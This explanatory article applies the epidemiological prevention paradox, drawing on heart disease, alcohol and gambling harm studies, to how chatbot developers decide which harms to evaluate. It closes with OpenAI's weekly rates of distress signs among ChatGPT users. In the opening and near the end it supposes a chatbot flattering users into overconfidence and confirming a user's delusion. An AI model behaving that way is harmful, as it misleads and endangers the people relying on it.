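# Population averages and high-risk minorities in choosing which chatbot harms to evaluate

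## What is the prevention paradox?

Companies that build AI chatbots test each new model before they release it, but they never have the time or staff to test for every harm it might do. Suppose a company has time for one more evaluation, meaning a repeatable test of how the model behaves. It could measure how the model responds to people in a suicidal crisis, who are a very small share of its users and who could die. Or it could measure whether the model's flattery leaves ordinary users a little too sure of their bad decisions, which harms each of them slightly but might affect most users. A worsened suicidal crisis is a rare severe harm, meaning grave harm to a small share of users, while slightly worse judgement is a diffuse mild harm, meaning a small loss to each of very many users.

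Epidemiologists, who study how disease is distributed in populations, have debated a similar choice since the early 1980s. They start from the prevention paradox, which is that for many diseases, most cases occur among the many people at low risk because few people are at high risk. This seems paradoxical because one expects the people in most danger to account for most of the cases. Researchers have since applied the idea to alcohol, suicide and gambling, though they still dispute whether it holds for gambling. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people used the same phrase for what is better called the "preparedness paradox". They meant that the public doubted the need for restrictions because the predicted wave of infections had not come, even though the restrictions may have prevented it.

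### Rose's two claims

Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, set out the argument in a 1981 article on heart disease, developed it in a 1985 paper and expanded it into a book in 1992. He distinguished the question of why one person falls ill and another does not from the question of why one population has far more of a disease than another. Doctors tend to treat these as one question, but the answers can differ. Rose imagined a country where everybody smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Inherited susceptibility would determine who got lung cancer there. A researcher who compared patients with healthy people would find no difference in their smoking and would conclude that the disease was genetic, even though smoking determined how many people got it.

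Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, used dirty water to show what this means for policy. Comparing children within a village might lead to advice about boiling water, while comparing villages might lead to a clean water supply. If researchers only compared chatbot users with one another, a fault that every user encounters would be hard to find, for the same reason as smoking in Rose's country.

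Rose's best-known example is Down syndrome, which becomes more likely as mothers get older. In the figures he used, the risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 34.6 per 1,000 for mothers of 45 and over, about fifty times as high. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all births, so they had 51% of the babies with Down syndrome. Mothers of 40 and over had only 13%, so a screening programme limited to this high-risk group would have missed 87% of cases.

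That is a claim about where cases come from. Rose also claimed that a measure that helps a population a great deal may help each member very little, because most of them would have stayed well anyway. He called this second claim the prevention paradox, but later writers use the name for either. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* (2025) quotes it for the small benefit to each person, and *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (2022) defines it by who bears most of the disease. It is less confusing to keep the name for the claim about where cases come from, which is the one that bears on where a tester should look.

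One claim can be true without the other. A 2026 review of heart disease prevention, *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action*, gives trial results for people whose five-year risk of a major vascular event (such as a heart attack or stroke) was below 10%. Lowering their LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L prevented about 11 events per 1,000 people treated, so doctors must treat about 91 people for five years to prevent one event. That ratio would be the same whether low-risk people had most of the population's heart attacks or very few of them.

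A low-risk group can still have much to gain from prevention. Rose had long congratulated himself on his own low coronary risk, until he realised that coronary heart disease was still by far the most common cause of death for a low-risk Western man like him.

### Two strategies

Rose's distinction leads to two ways of preventing harm. A high-risk strategy means finding the people most likely to be harmed and protecting them. A population strategy means changing the product or the environment to lower everyone's risk a little.

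Rose thought the high-risk strategy had real strengths because it suits the individual, directs limited effort to where the need is greatest, and motivates people. In one trial, his team screened about 20,000 London civil servants, identified about 1,500 smokers with other signs of heart or lung risk, and counselled a random half of them. Many quit smoking, and Rose thought this was because they knew they had a special reason to.

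The main weakness of the high-risk strategy is that it poorly predicts who will become ill. In a British study of heart disease, the most alarming group was the 2% of men who had both early signs of the disease and other risk factors. Only 22% of them had a heart attack within five years, and they accounted for only 12% of all the heart attacks. The strategy also leaves the underlying cause in place, so each generation includes new people who need protection.

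The population strategy targets the cause of a disease. Rose calculated from American data that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. But when each person gains so little, a small side effect can outweigh the benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one in a thousand people a year. Rose therefore presumed that removing a harmful exposure, such as smoke, was safe, but required evidence that adding something new, such as a pill, was safe too.

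He did not think the strategies usually compete, and current medical guidelines use both. In practice, though, *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) describes an "individualising pull", in which money, evaluation and political interest flow towards the people who look most at risk.

### The arithmetic

Whether low-risk people really do supply most of the cases depends on two numbers. Call *p* the share of people at high risk. Call *R* their relative risk: how many times likelier the harm is for them than for everyone else. In a population of *N* people, where each low-risk person has a chance *r* of harm, the high-risk group has *pN* × *Rr* cases and everyone else has (1 − *p*)*N* × *r*. *N* and *r* cancel, which leaves the high-risk group's share of all cases as

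*pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*)

The high-risk group's share of cases passes one half when *pR* is greater than 1 − *p*, or *R* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. Below that break-even point, the paradox holds. If the high-risk group is 5% of the population, the break-even point is 19. When its members are 10 times as likely as others to come to harm, they account for 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or 34% of cases. At 30 times, they account for 61%.

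| Share at high risk | Share of cases if R = 10 | Share of cases if R = 30 | Break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 23% | 99 |
| 5% | 34% | 61% | 19 |
| 10% | 53% | 77% | 9 |

A small group therefore needs a very high relative risk to account for most cases. Rose's mothers aged 40 and over had 1% of births, so they would have needed more than 99 times the risk of all younger mothers, but their risk was only about 15 times as high.

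Real cases can fall much closer to the break-even point. Rossow, Bogstrand and colleagues (2013), in *Associations between heavy episodic drinking and alcohol related injuries*, compared 413 injured patients at an Oslo hospital with 1,692 drinkers from a national survey. The 6.6% of drinkers who got clearly drunk several times a month or more accounted for 41.6% of the injuries. That implies a relative risk of about 10, below the break-even of about 14, so the paradox holds. Among men alone, 9.3% of drinkers accounted for 49.1% of injuries, almost exactly at the break-even point.

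The same study shows how easy it is to put the wrong *R* into the formula. People who got drunk several times a week had 34 times the odds of injury of drinkers who never got drunk. They were 2.8% of drinkers, so with *R* = 34 the formula would attribute half of all injuries to them. Their actual share was 26%. Part of the gap comes from the researchers' adjustment for age and sex, but most of it comes from the comparison group. The *R* in the formula has to compare the high-risk group with everyone else, while published figures often compare it with only the lowest-risk group.

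Whether the paradox holds also depends on how "high risk" is defined. O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues (2019), in *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland*, surveyed 4,338 drinkers and found that the 6.9% who were dependent on alcohol suffered 27% of the harms. They concluded that Ireland needed population measures. But if the high-risk group also includes people who were not dependent but drank heavily at least once a month, it makes up 38% of drinkers and suffered 62% of the harms, so the paradox no longer holds. Anyone who reports that the paradox holds or fails should therefore state how they defined high risk.

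The prevention paradox sometimes fails by any reasonable definition. Marmot notes that smokers accounted for 95% of the lung cancer deaths in a cohort of British civil servants. Smoking was both very dangerous and very common, and when half of a population is at high risk, the break-even *R* is 1. Most smokers in the cohort still did not die of lung cancer.

### From exposure to risk

Splitting people into two groups is a simplification. Risk usually varies continuously with exposure, such as drinks per week or hours of use, and the shape of that relationship largely determines which strategy works better.

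If the curve is a straight line from zero, so that twice the exposure brings twice the risk, a group's share of the cases equals its share of the total exposure. If the heaviest 5% of drinkers have 30% of the drunken evenings, they have 30% of the injuries, and cutting everyone's drunken evenings by a tenth cuts injuries by a tenth. The alcohol researcher Ole-Jørgen Skog argued that accidents and violence should follow roughly this pattern, and Rossow and colleagues found a close fit to a straight line in their Oslo data. If there is a sharp threshold instead, all the cases lie above it, and a general reduction helps only the people it brings back below the threshold, so a high-risk strategy makes more sense.

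Many curves lie in between, with each step in exposure multiplying the risk. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores in the prevention of disease* (Hingorani, 2025) gives an example. A polygenic risk score adds up many small genetic differences into one number, and people's scores form a bell curve. For a typical score, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the risk of disease by about 1.6. The scores of people who fall ill then form a second bell curve, only 0.4 standard deviations higher, and a cut-off that flags 5% of healthy people catches 11% of those who fall ill. For that cut-off to catch half of them, each standard deviation would have to multiply the risk by more than five.

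Hingorani also shows that a threshold can be an artefact of a chart's scales. Researchers had plotted heart disease risk against percentiles of such a score, and the line rose sharply above the 95th, as if a separate high-risk group began there. The same data formed a straight line when plotted with risk on a logarithmic scale and the score in standard deviations.

Better data can also remove an apparent threshold. *Dose–Response Relationships between Levels of Alcohol Use and Risks of Mortality* describes an early analysis of alcohol and tuberculosis that found no significant effect below 40 grams of alcohol a day and about three times the risk above it. This suggested that moderate drinking didn't raise the risk. A newer analysis, limited to studies of people with average drinking, found no threshold. Risk rose by about 2% with each daily gram and was already 57% higher at 25 grams.

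Nobody knows how the risk of harm changes with the amount of chatbot use. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) propose studying AI use much as epidemiologists study air pollution. They suspect that harm does not rise steadily with use, and that moderate use brings benefits while the extremes bring harms. If they are right, getting everyone to use chatbots a little less would deprive many people of a benefit. A population strategy could still work by changing how the chatbot behaves instead of how much people use it. Parikh and colleagues also warn that estimates for a whole population can hide harms concentrated in a few groups.

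### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts cases regardless of severity, so a bruise counts as much as a death. This has weakened the evidence on alcohol. Rossow and colleagues turned to hospital patients partly because the harms people report in surveys are often trivial. The Irish survey gave equal weight to fights, accidents, money troubles and strained friendships, and scored any harm that had happened "more than once" as two. That cap probably hid some of the harm to dependent drinkers, since 46% of them reported repeated harm to their finances, compared with 2% of low-risk drinkers.

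The burden of harm is the number of people harmed multiplied by the severity and duration of the harm. If the burden per case is *s* times as high in the high-risk group as elsewhere, *R* × *s* replaces *R* in the formula. A 5% group with a relative risk of 10 has 34% of the cases, but if its burden per case is three times as high, it has 61% of the total burden. The paradox can therefore hold for cases but not for burden in the same population. Choosing *s* requires moral judgement as well as measurement, and some philosophers deny that small harms to many people add up in this way.

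## Who bears most of the harm from gambling?

Gambling researchers have argued for about a decade over how much a small harm should count, and whether the prevention paradox holds for gambling depends largely on the answer. Gambling is a useful comparison for chatbots because so much of it now happens online, where companies record everything each customer does. These records show who spends the money, but most of the argument is about who comes to harm, which they do not show.

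### How concentrated gambling is

Surveys are a poor way to measure what people spend on gambling. When researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site for their overall win or loss in the previous thirty days, only 4.1% gave an answer within 10% of the figure in the site's records. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) therefore uses company records of a year of transactions, ending in June 2019, from 139,152 British accounts. The seven operators that supplied the data had 85.5% of Britain's regulated online betting market and 37.5% of its online market for slots, casino games and bingo.

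A small group of customers brought in most of the money:

| Accounts, ranked by amount staked | Share of operators' revenue | Minimum staked in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% | £70,176 |
| Top 5% | 66.9% | £12,420 |
| Top 10% | 79.0% | £4,568 |
| Top 20% | 89.2% | £1,389 |
| Bottom 50% | 0.51% | – |

Most businesses depend to some degree on a minority of their customers. Across 339 American companies, the top 20% of customers accounted for 67% of sales on average. Revenue is especially concentrated in gambling, though the degree varies by game. The top 1% of players brought in 60% of the revenue from virtual casino games and 34% from bingo.

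A Lorenz curve shows how spending is distributed across all customers. It ranks them by how much they spend and plots the share of customers counted so far against the share of revenue they account for. If everyone spent the same, the curve would be a straight diagonal. Economists usually start with the poorest person, but Forrest and McHale started with the biggest customer. Their curve reaches 37.4% of revenue at 1% of customers and 89.2% at 20%, and is almost flat across the bottom half. The Gini coefficient summarizes the curve in one number, which is the area between the curve and the diagonal divided by the area of the triangle on one side of the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone spends the same and 1 when a single customer accounts for all the revenue.

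The curve and the Gini coefficient measure how unevenly spending is spread across customers, not how dangerous a product is. Forrest and McHale imagine one product on which 1,000 customers each spend £2 a week and another on which 1,000 customers each spend £200 a week. Both have a Gini coefficient of 0, but only the second is likely to do much damage.

Gambling revenue is also harder to attribute to customers than revenue from most products, because some gamblers finish the year ahead. Suppose one customer loses £100, another wins £50 and everyone else breaks even. The operator earns £50, so the biggest loser has contributed 200% of its revenue. About 10% of the British customers finished ahead, and ranking customers by their losses produced this kind of result. A Canadian study had dealt with the problem by counting every winner's spending as zero. But then a heavy gambler who hits a jackpot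 drops out of the group of important customers, even though the casino can expect to win the money back later.

Forrest and McHale instead ranked customers by how much they staked over the year, then added up each group's losses. Luck has a large effect on how much people lose in a year but much less effect on how much they bet. Ranking people by stakes rather than losses affects who counts as a heavy gambler. Among customers of the betting company bwin, the rank correlation between the amount staked and the amount lost was only 0.50 for sports betting and 0.70 for casino games.

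They also had to include enough frequent players, since many accounts had been used to gamble only once. Of the 20,000 accounts they requested from each operator, 7,000 belonged to people who had gambled on at least 100 days, and only 1,000 to people who had gambled once. Because this selection would have made heavy gambling look far more common than it is, they weighted each account by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that frequent players counted for less and one-time players for more. The weighted sample represented 10.23 million accounts.

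One gap remains, because an account is not a person. Somebody who loses money on five different sites looks like five moderate customers.

Norway's records avoid much of this problem because a state monopoly, Norsk Tipping, offers most of the country's legal gambling and registers nearly all play. Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024), in *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, analysed a random 2% of its customers, or 39,995 people. The top 1% accounted for 17.9% of losses, the top 5% for 39.5% and the top 10% for 52.2%. Losses were much less concentrated than in Britain, but the comparison is rough because the Norwegian researchers ranked people by losses and left out the few who finished ahead. Their data also included lotteries, which people tend to play in similar amounts and which are popular enough that 90% of the customers had lost money on the main one, Lotto.

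Norway also capped each customer's total losses at 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month, with tighter caps on some games. The effect is clearest on Multix, a terminal with slot-like games and a monthly cap of 2,700 kroner, where the top 1% of players accounted for only 5.8% of losses, compared with 11.1% for Lotto. Yet the average Multix player lost 5,441 kroner in the year, more than four times as much as the average Lotto player, so judging the games by concentration alone would wrongly make Lotto the greater concern. The caps did not apply to foreign sites, where spending was more concentrated among people with a gambling problem. This 2.1% of people accounted for 46% of the turnover at foreign companies, compared with 17% of the turnover on legal Norwegian gambling.

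The length of the observation period also affects how concentrated revenue appears. In the Canadian casino data, the top 20% of players accounted for about 80% of revenue in any single month but 91.8% over the whole year. In one month's data, an occasional player who happens to be active looks much like a regular, but over a year the regulars spend much more.

### Heavy spending is an imperfect sign of harm

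Many of the customers near the top of these rankings had not lost much. Operators kept 8.7% of the money staked on betting and 4.2% of the money staked on slots, casino games and bingo, so a British customer just inside the top 20% had typically lost around £100 in the year. Forrest and McHale estimated that people at the edge of the top 1% typically lost a few thousand pounds, when the median British household had £29,400 a year to spend. How much harm losses of that size do could depend on a family's income, which the records don't include.

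Australian researchers have proposed spending limits above which the risk of harm starts to rise. Forrest and McHale estimate that the top 10% of British customers typically exceeded these limits. But in the Australian research, only 7–12% of gamblers who exceeded the limits came to harm, so a company that assumed all such customers were harmed would be wrong about most of them.

*Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) reports figures from a Finnish survey in which the biggest spenders and problem gamblers only partly overlapped. The 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending. Problem gamblers were 2.8% of gamblers and accounted for 18.8% of spending. Only 46% of problem gamblers were among the biggest spenders, and only 29% of the biggest spenders were problem gamblers. Most of the other big spenders probably had milder signs of trouble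 or none.

By those figures, big spenders were about 18 times as likely as other gamblers to have a gambling problem. That is a very strong association, but a group of 4.2% would have to be about 23 times as likely to account for half of all cases. The prevention paradox therefore narrowly holds here, since slightly more than half of the problem gamblers were outside the group a spending check would pick out.

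How far harm extends beyond the heaviest gamblers depends on how risk rises with spending. Kesaite and colleagues found seven studies of this, with conflicting results. Five found mostly exponential curves, in which risk stays low across most levels of gambling and then climbs steeply, which would mean that the heaviest gamblers suffer most of the harm. But some of these studies plotted categories of gambling as if they were evenly spaced, which can distort the curve. For example, if risk is proportional to the number of days on which people gamble, a graph of risk against days is a straight line. If a researcher instead spaces "monthly", "weekly" and "daily" equally along the axis, the line bends sharply upwards, because the real exposures are 12, 52 and 365 days a year.

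The two studies that avoided this mistake found no such bend. One, from Tasmania, found a straight line. The other used surveys from Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway and found either straight lines or "r-shaped" curves, in which risk rises quickly at first and then levels off. However, the four-country study used a method that reduces the influence of extreme cases, which may have hidden some harm among the heaviest gamblers.

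Kesaite and colleagues conclude that much of the harm may occur at moderate levels of gambling. The risk of harm must level off at some point as losses rise. In Britain, the top 1% of customers lost about 37 times the average amount, so if the average customer had a 3% risk of serious harm and risk rose in proportion to losses, theirs would be more than 100%. Proportional risk would also mean that the top 5%, who account for two-thirds of the losses, suffered two-thirds of the harm, which would not fit the paper's conclusion. Because risk levels off, a larger share of the harm falls on everyone else, but the seven studies do not settle how much larger.

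### What should count as harm?

Most studies sort gamblers with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which has nine questions, each scored from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"). A total of 0 means non-problem gambler, 1 or 2 means low-risk, 3 to 7 means moderate-risk, and 8 or more means problem gambler. The labels are a little misleading, since "low-risk" sounds like a forecast but describes people who already have a symptom or two.

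The questions also mix causes, such as going back another day to win back lost money, with effects, such as stress or trouble in the household. If researchers use the index to define the high-risk group and then count harms, they can end up using the same complaints for both. The term "problem gambling" mixes causes and effects too. According to *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits*, many jurisdictions use it for any gambling that has adverse consequences.

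Canale, Vieno and Griffiths (2016), in *The extent and distribution of gambling-related harms and the prevention paradox*, looked for the paradox in a survey of 7,756 people in Britain. Most people who reported harm were not among those who spent the most time and money gambling, and the harms extended to low-risk and moderate-risk gamblers. They concluded that prevention might need to address the whole population. But they had adapted their list of harms from the diagnostic criteria for pathological gambling, and most of what they counted was closer to a symptom of addiction than to an injury. The rate of "dependence harm", such as impaired control, was 16.4%, and the rate of chasing losses was 7.9%. The rate of social harm, such as damage to relationships, was 2.2%.

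Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, objected that the research in general confused behaviour with harm. They also thought that researchers had wrongly put some people in the low-risk group and had set the threshold for harm so low that trivial experiences counted. They criticised yes-or-no scoring, which, like the cap on repeated harms in the Irish alcohol survey, understates the harm to the people at highest risk.

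One of their targets was a 2016 study for the Australian state of Victoria, led by the psychologist Matthew Browne. His team listed 72 harms, from reduced savings to attempted suicide, and surveyed gamblers about them. People then rated descriptions of typical bundles of these harms against known diseases. They also answered time trade-off questions, which ask how much healthy life someone would accept in place of a longer life with the condition. If nine healthy years seem as good as ten years with the condition, the condition has a disability weight of 0.1, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Low-risk gamblers had the mildest bundles, but there were so many of them that they had the largest total burden as a group.

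Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, replied that their critics were still thinking like clinicians. Delfabbro and King wanted a meaningful threshold below which an experience would not count as harm. Browne and Rockloff answered that harm comes in degrees, and that no threshold is needed if raters can answer "none at all". They preferred to have gamblers, experts and the public, rather than researchers, judge which harms are trivial. They also pointed out that the Victorian study had added up the burden of harm, so it had not tested the prevention paradox, which is about cases.

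They conceded that the wording of the questions and the stigma of gambling might have raised the ratings of mild harm, though they thought only a very large bias could change their conclusion. They also conceded that nobody had yet subtracted the benefits of gambling, such as enjoyment. This omission matters most for light gamblers, whose harms are small enough that modest enjoyment could cancel them. A later Tasmanian study weighed benefits against harms and found that gambling probably left Tasmanians worse off overall.

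Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2020) returned to the question of trivial harms in *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, going through the Victorian list item by item. They argued that six of the ten harms that low-risk gamblers reported most often were mere substitution, meaning that people had spent time or money on gambling instead of on something else. Of the low-risk gamblers, 21.0% reported reduced savings and 19.7% spending less on other recreation. A person who buys a ticket to a football match every week could report both. Far fewer reported clearer harms, such as paying bills late (1.9%) or not fully attending to their children's needs (0.6%). Delfabbro and colleagues proposed keeping the milder items but giving them less weight, for instance by counting reduced savings only when the person rated it as at least a moderate problem.

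Some evidence suggests that the disputed items do indicate real harm. Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*, describe a study of 1,742 people in Victoria that examined five items critics had dismissed. People who reported any of the five had lower wellbeing and more psychological distress, while gamblers who reported no harms were indistinguishable from people who did not gamble. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reducing one's savings by gambling is no different from buying a football ticket, but they don't show that gambling caused the distress. Someone who drinks heavily or is short of money for other reasons may be unhappy and also report that gambling has reduced their savings. Browne and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to separate the effects of gambling from those of conditions that often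 accompany it, such as alcohol abuse.

### Mild harms are spread out and severe harms are concentrated

In *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox* (2018), Browne and Rockloff tested the paradox using a sample of 1,524 gamblers, weighted to match Victoria. For most of the 72 harms, low-risk and moderate-risk gamblers together accounted for the majority of cases. This was true even of some serious harms, such as losing a job, separating from a partner and experiencing domestic violence. Some rare and severe harms were exceptions.

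That study still used the PGSI to define who was at high risk, so its measure of risk overlapped with its measure of harm. In *Gambling Harm and the Prevention Paradox in Massachusetts*, Volberg, Zorn and colleagues (2021) removed most of this overlap. They used surveys of more than 5,000 people who gambled at least monthly, grouped them by seven questions about loss of control and dependence, and left out questions about consequences. They then counted twenty possible harms. The questions were about significant problems, so reduced savings alone would not have qualified. The three lower-risk groups still accounted for 72.9% of the harms.

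This is probably the best evidence that the paradox in gambling doesn't come only from counting trivial items. But the high-risk group included only people with at least five of the seven signs of lost control or dependence, so someone with three or four was in a lower-risk group. As with the Irish drinkers, a broader definition of high risk would have put more of the harm in the high-risk group.

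Volberg and colleagues also looked at how many harms each gambler reported. The highest group made up less than a third of the gamblers who reported one, two or three harms, but more than 70% of those who reported six or seven and at least 90% of those who reported nine or more. In this survey, the lower groups would therefore account for most of the people with at least one harm, even though the highest group accounted for most of those with many.

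The pattern varies by place. A Finnish study with a similar design found that the highest-risk group accounted for more than half of the health, relationship and illegal harms, whereas in Massachusetts it accounted for only 37.2% of illegal harms and 32.0% of relationship harms. In a New South Wales survey limited to moderate to severe harms, problem gamblers accounted for about half. *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* (Raybould, Larkin and Tunney, 2021) reviewed 59 studies and also found that lower-risk gamblers generally account for most of the harms that researchers count, while problem gamblers account for the most severe ones.

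Data from Japan show how steadily the balance shifts with severity. Hwang, So and colleagues (2024), in *National burden of gambling in Japan*, surveyed 3,063 gamblers about the same 72 harms and scaled the answers up to the country's 39 million gamblers. People who scored 8 or more on the PGSI were only 1.5% of them. They had 9.1 harms each on average, compared with 0.3 for people who scored 0, and accounted for very different shares of different harms:

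| Harm from gambling in 2019 | Estimated number of people | Share who scored 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced savings | 3,339,000 | 10% |
| Regret about gambling | 805,900 | 22% |
| Less time with people they care about | 613,400 | 26% |
| Increased credit card debt | 186,300 | 59% |
| Separation or end of a relationship | 79,100 | 72% |
| Attempted suicide | 19,900 | 91% |
| Loss of a job | 47,700 | 100% |

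A few results don't fit this pattern. Hwang and colleagues estimate that 66% of the people who went bankrupt because of gambling scored 0 on the PGSI, and they suggest that the damage may have come from gambling in earlier years. Survey error may also explain some of this result. The number 19,500 recurs among people who scored 0, for harms as different as petty theft, emergency medical treatment and exclusion from study. This suggests that one respondent, or very few, represented 19,500 people after weighting. If that respondent ticked boxes carelessly, the estimates include thousands of people who were not harmed. The estimates for rare harms in the high-risk group are less exposed to this error because each respondent there represented far fewer people.

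### How the weights decide the answer

Disability weights turn a count of people into a burden of harm. The weights from Victoria were 0.13 for a low-risk gambler, 0.29 for a moderate-risk gambler and 0.44 for a problem gambler. An invented town of 120 gamblers shows what they do:

| Group | People | Weight | Burden | Share of burden | Share if the low-risk weight is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
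| Low-risk | 80 | 0.13 | 10.4 | 44% | 11% |
| Moderate-risk | 30 | 0.29 | 8.7 | 37% | 59% |
| Problem gamblers | 10 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 19% | 30% |

With the Victorian weights, low-risk gamblers bear the largest share of the burden. If the harm weight for low-risk gamblers were 0.02 instead, they would bear the smallest share in the same town. Their burden is smaller than that of problem gamblers at any weight below 0.055. Browne and Rockloff were right that the bias in the ratings would have to be large to make the low-risk group's burden wrongly appear larger than that of problem gamblers, since it would have to more than double the true weight.

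However, problem gamblers bear less than half of the total harm in this town even if low-risk gamblers are given a weight of zero, because the moderate-risk group is so large and so badly affected. Problem gamblers would bear most of the harm only if the moderate-risk weight were also cut to below 0.15. The published argument is mostly about the low-risk group, but moderate-risk gamblers bear a large part of the harm under either set of weights.

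Each group's share of the burden also depends on its size. *A mapping review of research on gambling harm in three regulatory environments* reports that in Australia in 2015, 4.2% of the population were low-risk gamblers, 2.6% were moderate-risk gamblers and 1.1% were problem gamblers. With the Victorian weights, the low-risk group bears 31% of the burden, the moderate-risk group 42% and problem gamblers 27%. The low-risk group no longer bears the largest share, even with its weight left at 0.13.

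A weight of 0.13 is probably too high for low-risk gamblers as a whole. It is about what burden-of-disease studies give to moderate anxiety, and a person can be classed as a low-risk gambler for answering "sometimes" to a single question. In a survey of 7,626 people in Victoria, only 29.2% of low-risk gamblers reported any of ten common harms. If 0.13 is an average over all low-risk gamblers, and those who reported none of the ten harms had a weight of zero, the rest would have to average about 0.45, which is as bad as being a problem gambler. Some of those who reported none of the ten may have had other harms, but scores on the short list closely track scores on the full list of 72.

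Other methods have nevertheless given similar results. One study compared people's scores on a general wellbeing questionnaire, with non-problem gamblers as the baseline. It attributed 46.2% of the lost wellbeing to low-risk gamblers, 38.5% to moderate-risk gamblers and 15.3% to problem gamblers. In Tasmania, researchers who linked disability weights to the ten-item list attributed 17.8% of the burden to problem gamblers. The agreement gives some support to the ratings, since a wellbeing questionnaire does not require anyone to judge how bad gambling is. But such a comparison counts every difference in wellbeing between the groups as harm from gambling. If low-risk gamblers are slightly less happy for some other reason, the comparison would wrongly attribute a large total loss to gambling, because there are so many of them.

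By 2021 the two camps agreed on more than their exchanges suggest. Delfabbro and his colleagues had tried several ways of classifying 554 gamblers as harmed or unharmed, and found that each group's share of the harm depended heavily on where they set the threshold. Browne and colleagues accepted this in their review, writing that "any number of answers to the PP [prevention paradox] can be generated" by someone who is selective about outcomes or thresholds. They propose dropping the categories and measuring lost wellbeing on a continuous scale.

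Weighting harms by severity is an improvement, because a bad week no longer counts as much as a bankruptcy. Setting the weights still requires a judgement about mild harm. A critic who thinks reduced savings are not a harm will want to give them a weight of zero, which has the same effect as putting them below the threshold. The practical advantage of weights is that readers can see them, change one, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

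### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot companies should expect use to be skewed, as it is for many consumer products, and the skew to look larger over a year than over a month. They should also expect heavy users and harmed users to overlap only partly. Gambling companies can measure spending exactly, but looking only at high spenders still misses about half of the problem gamblers in Finland.

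Estimates of chatbot harm are also sensitive to the weight given to mild harm, probably more so than estimates of gambling harm. The invented town had eight low-risk gamblers for every problem gambler. Suppose a chatbot slightly worsens the judgement of 10,000 users for each user whose suicidal crisis it worsens, and suppose the crisis has a weight of 0.5. The mild harm then has the larger total burden if its weight is above 0.00005, which amounts to about half an hour of healthy life per year. Time trade-off questions cannot measure a weight that small, so a developer's claim that either harm outweighs the other would rest mostly on an assumed weight.

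In the Massachusetts study, Volberg and colleagues kept the questions that defined risk separate from the questions about harm. A chatbot developer could do the same to avoid circular results. If a developer identifies high-risk users by signs of distress in their messages and then counts distress as the harm, the high-risk group will appear to have nearly all of it.

Chatbot use has no measure comparable to money lost gambling. A gambler's losses directly measure exposure, in the same unit for every game, and are also part of the harm. Hours and messages are much weaker measures. A ranking by hours of use would place someone who spends three hours a day debugging software with a chatbot above someone who spends twenty minutes a day having a delusion confirmed.

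Gamblers can also usually tell when gambling has emptied their savings, so researchers can give them a list of harms and ask which ones gambling caused. A person made slightly overconfident by a chatbot may never notice, and so would honestly report no harm.

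## How many chatbot users face severe harm, and who are they?

Nobody has counted how often chatbots cause severe harm, although it is easier to notice than slightly worse judgement. The most widely quoted figures are counts of people whose messages show signs of distress, whatever the cause.

### Signs of distress

Those figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, estimated how many of its users show each of three signs in a given week:

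| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Users per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, and mania is a state of extreme energy and poor judgement. The third row shows OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance, which is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

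The rates date from October 2025, and researchers and journalists were still relying on them a year later. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% rate to 900 million weekly users, which gave 1.35 million people a week with suicidal plans or intent. ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, and the research firm Sacra reports that an OpenAI product lead put the number at 1.2 billion in November 2026. With 1.2 billion users, the same rates would mean 840,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning.

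OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that might change materially as its methods and users changed. Because the signs are so rare, small differences in measurement change the totals a lot. The software also flags some people by mistake, which OpenAI accepts to catch a useful share of real cases. Some users show more than one sign, so the rows cannot be added together. Depending on the overlap, between 0.15% and 0.37% of users show at least one sign in a week.

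OpenAI has not published a yearly figure for users who show suicidal signs. Its weekly figure of 0.15% implies a yearly share somewhere between 0.15%, if the same people show signs every week, and nearly 8%, if different people do each week.

This makes it hard to compare ChatGPT's users with everyone else. In recent US government surveys, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and between 1% and 2% said they had made a plan. If 1.5% of ChatGPT's users made a plan each year, spent about five weeks planning, and mentioned it to ChatGPT in each of those weeks, about 0.15% would mention it in an average week, which matches OpenAI's figure. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia, almost five times the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But many people with schizophrenia have no acute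 symptoms in a given week, and many do not use ChatGPT. OpenAI's rates are therefore about what one might expect if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health, but they are also compatible with ChatGPT harming thousands of people.

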